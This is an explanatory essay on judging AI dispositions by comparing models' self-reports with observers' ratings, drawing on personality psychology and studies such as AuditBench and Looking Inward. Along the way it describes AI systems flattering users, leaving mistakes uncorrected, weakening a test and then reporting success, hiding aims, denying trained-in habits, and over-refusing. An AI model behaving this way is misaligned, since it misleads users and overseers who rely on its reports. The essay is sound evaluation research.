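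*Sycophancy* is easier to see in some forms than in others. Anyone can see that a model has called a business plan brilliant, but a reader has to spot the mistake in a sales forecast to notice that the model left it uncorrected. The same two judges agreed fairly well with the person when labeling responses for sycophancy. Discovering the tendency may be much harder. In AuditBench, an agent that could only chat usually failed to identify models that defer to mistaken users.

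*Dishonesty under pressure* often produces text that looks like honest text. "All tests pass" reads the same whether or not the agent weakened a test. The two model judges agreed with the person less about deception than about sycophancy, though the sample was small. How easily a reader can detect dishonesty depends heavily on how much of the record they have. The final message alone gives them almost no evidence, but the full list of actions lets them find the edited test, and if they also have the original test, they can see what the edit changed.

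*Concealed aims* are the hardest to see, almost by definition, because a model that hides an aim tries not to reveal it. Direct evidence is scarce. Researchers have trained models to deny their habits, but a habit such as flattery still appears in conversation, whereas a competent model with a hidden aim might wait years before acting on it. A model may also be bad at hiding its aim. Its written reasoning could mention the aim, or its choices could favor the same outcome often enough to form a pattern across thousands of transcripts. An aim that is barely visible in one transcript may therefore still be detectable.

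More complete records may make these last two dispositions easier to judge, as closeness does for emotional stability in people. A relative hears worries that a colleague doesn't, and an evaluator with the agent's reasoning, tool results and files can see things that a reader of its final messages can't. This is an analogy rather than a finding. A relative has also seen the person in varied situations over many years, which a complete record of one task can't match.

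When a trait is evaluative, readers may disagree about it even when they see the same behavior. One may call a gentle reply to a grieving user tactful, while another calls it sycophantic. Using several judges and a clear definition should help, just as averaging relatives' ratings helps in judging a person's agreeableness. Adding judges would not help detect a concealed aim that left no trace in the transcript.

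Training can also make a disposition harder to see. Suppose a model flatters in 20% of its replies, half of them by praising openly and half by leaving mistakes uncorrected. Raters notice 90% of the open praise and 30% of the uncorrected mistakes, and training removes exactly the flattery they notice. Open praise then falls from 10% of replies to 1%, but uncorrected mistakes fall only from 10% to 7%. If later readers are as observant as the raters, the flattery they notice falls from 12% of replies to 3%, a drop of 75%. The actual rate falls from 20% to 8%, a drop of 60%, and most of what remains is the kind readers usually miss.

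## What an AI system's account of itself adds

When transcripts hold little evidence of a disposition, such as a tendency to leave users' mistakes uncorrected, an evaluator can ask the model about it. The answer adds something only if it rests on information the evaluator lacks and if the model's training and instructions haven't distorted the answer too much. Psychologists have studied when people's descriptions of themselves meet similar conditions.

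### When people know themselves best

Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, proposed the self-other knowledge asymmetry model, which makes two predictions. People should judge themselves more accurately than others do on traits that are hard to observe, such as anxiety. Others should be more accurate on highly evaluative traits, such as intelligence. Each prediction needs a premise, which Vazire explains in the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010):

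- *Private access.* People know things about their own thoughts and feelings that nobody else can observe.
- *Distorting motives.* People have too much at stake to judge neutrally how intelligent or attractive they are. The distortion can make their self-image too good or too bad.

To test the model, Vazire had 165 volunteers rate themselves, and had four friends and up to four strangers rate each of them. She compared these ratings with how the volunteers did on a set of tasks. Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010) describes the tasks. The volunteers took an IQ test, took part in a leaderless group discussion, and gave a two-minute speech to a stern experimenter about what they liked and disliked about their bodies. Coders then looked for signs of anxiety in videos of the speeches, such as nervous hand movements.

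People's own ratings were more accurate than their friends' for anxiety and self-esteem, and less accurate for intelligence and creativity. The two did not differ in accuracy for talkativeness and assertiveness, and even strangers judged extraversion about as well as friends did.

Vazire reports in *Knowing Others and Being Known* that close others often rated a person's intelligence higher than the person did, so the friends' advantage did not come from being stricter. Close others still rated the most intelligent people highest. Self-ratings were too high for some people and too low for others, so they hardly reflected who was more intelligent.

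Later tests partly support the model. According to *Believing in one's abilities*, other people often judged someone's verbal intelligence more accurately than that person did, as the model predicts. For creativity, though, both the person and others often had some insight.

An earlier study, *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (2008), looked at everyday behavior instead of traits. Vazire and Mehl asked 80 students how often they did 20 things compared with the average person. Friends, parents and partners answered the same questions about them. The students then wore the electronically activated recorder for four days, which produced about 300 usable clips per student. The table shows some of the correlations.

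| Behavior | Self-description and recordings | Others' ratings and recordings | Self-description and others' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching TV | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Arguing | 0.28 | −0.05 | 0.36 |
| Attending class | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Crying | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Average of all 20 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

Students and the people close to them were, on average, equally accurate about the students' behavior. The 61 other people whom Vazire and Mehl asked beforehand had expected people to judge themselves clearly more accurately than others would for 24 of 25 behaviors.

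The last column shows self-other agreement, which doesn't tell us who was right. Agreement about attending class was high, but only the friends and relatives predicted it well. Agreement about crying was also fairly high, but neither side predicted the recordings well, possibly because the recorder picked up crying in only about 0.1% of clips.

The two accounts together predicted behavior better than either one alone. If self-descriptions correlate *s* with the criterion, others' ratings correlate *o* with it, and the two correlate *a* with each other, their best weighted sum has a correlation *R* with the criterion, where

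R² = (s² + o² − 2soa) / (1 − a²)

With the averages from the table, *R* is about 0.31. If the two accounts matched perfectly, the second would add nothing and *R* would stay at 0.26. If they were unrelated, *R* would be 0.37. So when both accounts have some accuracy, the second adds more if it differs from the first.

### Whether models have private access

A person who says they rarely argue can check that against their memory of the past month. A model in a new conversation usually has no record of its other conversations, so an evaluator with 100 transcripts has seen more of its behavior than it can look up. The model's account of itself has to come from its weights and the text in its context. Because the weights help determine its behavior, the model could in principle have access to its own tendencies that no observer has, but whether it can report them is an open question.

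Some apparent self-knowledge doesn't require private access. In one study mentioned earlier, models' answers about their own sycophancy matched their behavior only when both occurred in the same session. The model could read whichever came first and stay consistent with it, and an observer could have read it too.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, devised a stricter test, using models that are now outdated:

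1. They trained a model on 30,000 questions about its own replies, such as what the second character of its answer to a certain prompt would be.
2. They trained a different model to answer the same kind of question about the first model, with equally many examples.
3. They asked both models to predict the first model's replies on tasks that neither had trained on.

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better (49.4%) than Llama predicted it (36.6%). If the models predicting themselves had only learned patterns from the examples, the outside models should have done about as well. More examples hardly helped the outside model, whose accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

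Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from another model. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Afterward, its predictions of its own behavior matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the model drew on something other than remembered facts about itself.

The advantage did not extend to sycophancy, which is the kind of disposition that matters here. When the models predicted whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o, given the same examples, was right 76.5% of the time. Models also failed to predict the length of their replies or the sentiment of a movie review they would write.

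Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally working out the beginning of its reply and then reading off the property it was asked about. This could work for one word but probably not for a page of text. A disposition such as over-refusal involves many long replies to different users, so working out the start of one reply would reveal little about it. The models also needed training to predict themselves. Before it, they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer.

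More recent results don't settle whether newer models have better access. In Hung's study, models' predictions of their choices matched the choices almost exactly. But the choices were also short answers to hypothetical questions, and no second model tried to predict them, so the match might not require private access. Most other recent studies test only whether self-descriptions match behavior. A mismatch makes self-reports less useful but doesn't rule out private access, since a model could have it and still describe itself the way its training taught it to.

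### How training shapes self-descriptions

Training can distort a model's self-description in the way Vazire's second premise requires, even if the model feels no pride or embarrassment. Developers train models on examples and ratings that favor certain descriptions, and raters will usually like a model that calls itself careful and helpful. Contreras cites earlier work in which models' answers shifted toward the desirable end of the scale by up to 1.2 standard deviations over the course of a questionnaire.

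*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six small models before and after their assistant training. Afterward, the models' self-reports showed more openness and agreeableness and less neuroticism, and most of their scores varied less from run to run. The training may really have made the models more agreeable, in which case the new self-reports are accurate.

AuditBench offers a clearer case, because the researchers knew which behaviors they had trained into the models. Before the researchers trained them not to confess, models that had learned a behavior from documents confessed to it far more often than models that had learned it from example conversations. Models may report what they have read about themselves more readily than what they have learned to do, though the conversations may also have taught them how to answer questions about their behavior.

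If training raised every model's self-rating by the same amount, the ratings would still rank models correctly, much as the friends' generous ratings ranked people. Training that shifts models' self-ratings by different amounts is a more serious problem, because the ranking then partly reflects how developers want their models to present themselves.

### A questionnaire about what assistants do

Earlier studies mostly gave models questionnaires written for people. If the answers didn't match behavior, the reason could be that human trait words don't fit AI systems. To address this, Contreras wrote 300 items about things assistants do, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Factor analysis of the 240 agree-or-disagree items produced five traits, measured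 by 100 of the items.

Contreras then sent every model 20 everyday requests, five times each, and collected 2,500 replies. Three model judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the replies, skipping those from their own company's models. A group of 151 people made 906 ratings of a sample of 300 replies. The table shows how the models' average scores from the three sources correlated.

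| Trait | What a high score means | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Stays in scope and withholds judgment | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
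| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and model judges largely agreed on how the models differed, but the models' descriptions of themselves hardly reflected those differences. The match averaged 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18), so even a moderate average match is unlikely. The models' answers were highly consistent, with reliabilities of at least 0.93 for all five traits, so a developer who checked only reliability would have thought the questionnaire excellent.

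Self-reports failed most clearly on guardedness. People's ratings of it had a reliability of 0.62, the highest of the five, so a perfect self-report could have correlated about 0.79 with them, but the actual correlation was slightly negative. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, and people rated it nearly two standard deviations above average.

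Vazire's model offers a possible explanation. Guardedness is visible, but developers care a lot about it, so training may shape how a model describes its caution regardless of how it actually behaves. Contreras makes a similar suggestion. Verbosity is also visible but less evaluative, and it was the only trait on which self-reports partly matched people's ratings. But five traits are too few to test this explanation.

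The match on verbosity is uncertain because its interval includes zero. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity hardly correlated with the number of words a model wrote (0.12). It correlated somewhat better with the number of unrequested offers of further help (0.35), which is closer to the subject of the questions.

The questionnaire's format may account for part of the overall mismatch. In sixty of the items, the model read a description of a situation and chose among four replies. Contreras compared these with the agree-or-disagree items on the same subjects and found almost no correlation between how the two formats ranked the models (−0.07 on average). The models' self-descriptions therefore differed between formats, as well as from the observers' judgments. The behavior sample was also narrow, since 20 requests can't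 cover everything an assistant does.

Self-descriptions also correlated only weakly with Zhao and colleagues' style factors, and the chatbots in Zou and colleagues' study often described themselves differently from how their users described them.

### Why model judges seemed to side with the models

On responsiveness, self-reports correlated 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. There are several possible reasons:

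- *A shared idea of a good assistant.* The responsiveness items cover many qualities that developers want in an assistant. Judges and targets have had similar training, so the judges may reward the same qualities that the targets claim to have.
- *Superficial features.* Judges might favor long or heavily formatted replies. But adjusting for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not weaken the correlation between self-reports and judges. It rose to 0.67.
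- *Less noise.* The judges rated nearly all the replies, while people rated about 12 per model. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation with people's ratings only to 0.26, however, so noise explains just part of the gap.
- *Chance.* The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is statistically significant at p = 0.04. If Contreras had run the same test on all five traits, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result without any real difference would be about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵).

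Contreras also tested whether one underlying quality could explain all three correlations. Suppose self-reports, judges' ratings and people's ratings correlate *a*, *b* and *c* with that quality and have nothing else in common. Judges' ratings then correlate *ab* with self-reports and *bc* with people's ratings, while self-reports and people's ratings correlate *ac*. The product of the first two correlations is *ab²c*, which can't exceed *ac* because *b²* is at most 1. The correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should therefore be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31.

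The observed 0.18 is lower, which suggests that the judges and the self-reports share something that people's ratings lack. But the interval for the shortfall includes zero, and the sample has only 25 models, some from the same developer, so the finding is a reason for caution but doesn't establish a bias. Researchers validating a self-report questionnaire should also check it against people's ratings, because a match with model judges could come from something that the judges and the models answering the questionnaire both got from training.

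### From self-descriptions to decisions

In a second part of their study, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues gave 12 models questionnaires and tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. They tested whether each trait predicted results on each task in the direction found in research on people. About 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the expected direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model was an exception, with 82% of its links in the expected direction.

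These figures are weaker evidence against self-reports than they seem. Because each model was analyzed separately, the analysis mostly tested whether small changes in a model's questionnaire answers went along with changes in its behavior. This is a bit like checking whether someone who scores 4.1 on agreeableness on Monday and 4.0 on Tuesday gives in more on Monday. The expected directions of these relationships were also based on human patterns. A model that calls itself extraverted but takes few risks departs from those patterns without necessarily misdescribing itself.

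*The Personality Illusion* also reports that telling models to be agreeable strongly raised their self-rated agreeableness but had no clear effect on sycophancy, measured by whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma when the user disagreed. Persona prompts can affect behavior, as with the agreeable agents that gave up more of their refund. But someone who relied on the questionnaire would have expected the prompt to affect how models responded to disagreement about the moral dilemmas too.

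Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, linked self-reports and behavior more closely. They reworded questionnaire items as statements about giving advice, for example that someone upset with another person should try to see that person's side. They then had a language model write situations for each statement in which a user must choose between two actions, one that follows the statement and one that goes against it. In one situation, a flash sale on a dream trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Three people checked every situation, and ten others chose the action they preferred.

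The researchers asked 25 models to rate their agreement with the statements and to advise the users. For this comparison, they used only situations where fewer than 70% of people agreed on what to do, so that an obviously right answer wouldn't determine the advice. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most of them recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

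That contrast has a weakness, because rating yourself in the middle of a scale isn't equivalent to recommending the impulsive option in half of a set of situations. How tempting that option is depends on which situations the researchers chose, and people were also divided about these ones. Comparing rankings avoids the problem. If self-reports were informative, the models that rated themselves most impulsive should also have given the most impulsive advice, but Taubenfeld and colleagues found that they often didn't. The models also had to recommend a single action, so the results may not apply when they are free to hedge.

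### Answers that repeat the prompt

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, studied what happens to self-reports during a conversation. They told seven models to play people with low, moderate or high levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and talk with a neutral partner about a typical workday. After 6, 12 and 18 turns, each model filled in an ADHD questionnaire in character, and three model judges rated the conversation so far without seeing the persona prompt. Scores could range from 0 to 36.

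| Persona and source | After 6 turns | After 12 | After 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High ADHD, self-report | 28.2 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| High ADHD, judges | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate ADHD, self-report | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| Moderate ADHD, judges | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |

The self-reports hardly changed, while the judges saw less and less of the persona. Each of the judges' ratings covered the whole conversation up to that point, so the persona may have faded more in the later turns than the table shows. If each rating was a simple average over the conversation so far, the last six turns of the high-ADHD persona would have scored about 11.4 on their own.

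The self-reports most likely stayed steady because the persona description was still in the prompt when the models answered. In a separate experiment, models with the same high-ADHD prompt wrote just one story about their workday, and their self-reports averaged 29.0. Eighteen turns of conversation therefore made almost no difference to how the models described themselves. The same problem affected the self-ratings of Huang and Hadfi's simulated people.

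It is less certain that the persona itself faded. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues note that later topics may have offered fewer occasions to show ADHD, that the neutral partner did little to bring it out, and that the judges may have treated longer texts differently. Five psychologists' ratings closely matched the judges' on 20 of the single stories, but this comparison did not include the long conversations. The judges also agreed less with each other as the conversations went on.

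Self-reports and observers' ratings also differed when the models had no persona to repeat. Models without a persona prompt rated themselves 14.7 on average, while judges who read their workday stories rated them 2.2. Perhaps the models chose middling answers because nothing in the conversation pointed to a better one.

### When to ask, and how to read a disagreement

An answer that repeats the prompt can still be useful if the evaluator hasn't seen the prompt. Suppose a shop's assistant never mentions cheaper products, and the transcripts omit its prompt. If the assistant says it has instructions to promote the shop's own brand, the evaluator learns of a possible cause and can test it by removing those instructions and sending the same requests again.

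An admission can also be informative, depending on how the developer trained the model. Suppose half of a group of models have a bad habit, and models without it falsely admit to it 5% of the time. If models with the habit admit to it 51% of the time, like the AuditBench models that learned from documents, an admission raises the probability of the habit from 50% to 91%, and a denial lowers it to 34%. After the stronger training against confession, those AuditBench models confessed only about 2% of the time. At that rate, a denial would leave the probability almost unchanged, at about 51%.

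Low self-other agreement does not by itself show which side is wrong, or even that either is. Vazire gives the example of Laura, who calls herself shy although her friends say she isn't. If she talks easily at parties but worries about what everyone thinks of her, she is describing her feelings and her friends are describing her behavior. Similarly, a model that calls itself cautious may be describing how it handles medical questions, while observers have only seen it recommend restaurants.

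Low agreement between self-reports and observers' ratings doesn't tell an evaluator how much the self-reports would help, because it can fit very different levels of accuracy. Suppose observers' ratings correlate 0.50 with models' true guardedness, and self-reports correlate 0.09 with those ratings. If self-reports correlate 0.10 with true guardedness, combining them with the ratings raises the correlation only from 0.50 to 0.503. If they correlate 0.40 with it, combining them raises the correlation to 0.61.

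To find out whether a model's self-reports or people's ratings are more accurate, the evaluator needs a measure that depends on neither. Contreras tried to measure guardedness this way by counting phrases that usually signal a refusal. The counts correlated 0.39 with the models' self-reports, though the interval narrowly includes zero, and −0.42 with people's ratings. Contreras set the measure aside because it conflicted with those ratings. That may well be right, since a list of phrases is crude and might count "I can't recommend this enough" as a refusal. But if a measure is kept only when it agrees with people's ratings, it can't provide independent evidence that those ratings are accurate.

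The model judges' ratings support the people's view of guardedness, though both groups read replies to the same 20 requests and could make the same mistakes. A better test would use several hundred new requests that sound dangerous but are harmless. Someone who doesn't know which model wrote each reply would check whether the reply answers the question. The evaluator could then see whether adding self-reports to the observers' ratings predicts the results better than the ratings alone.
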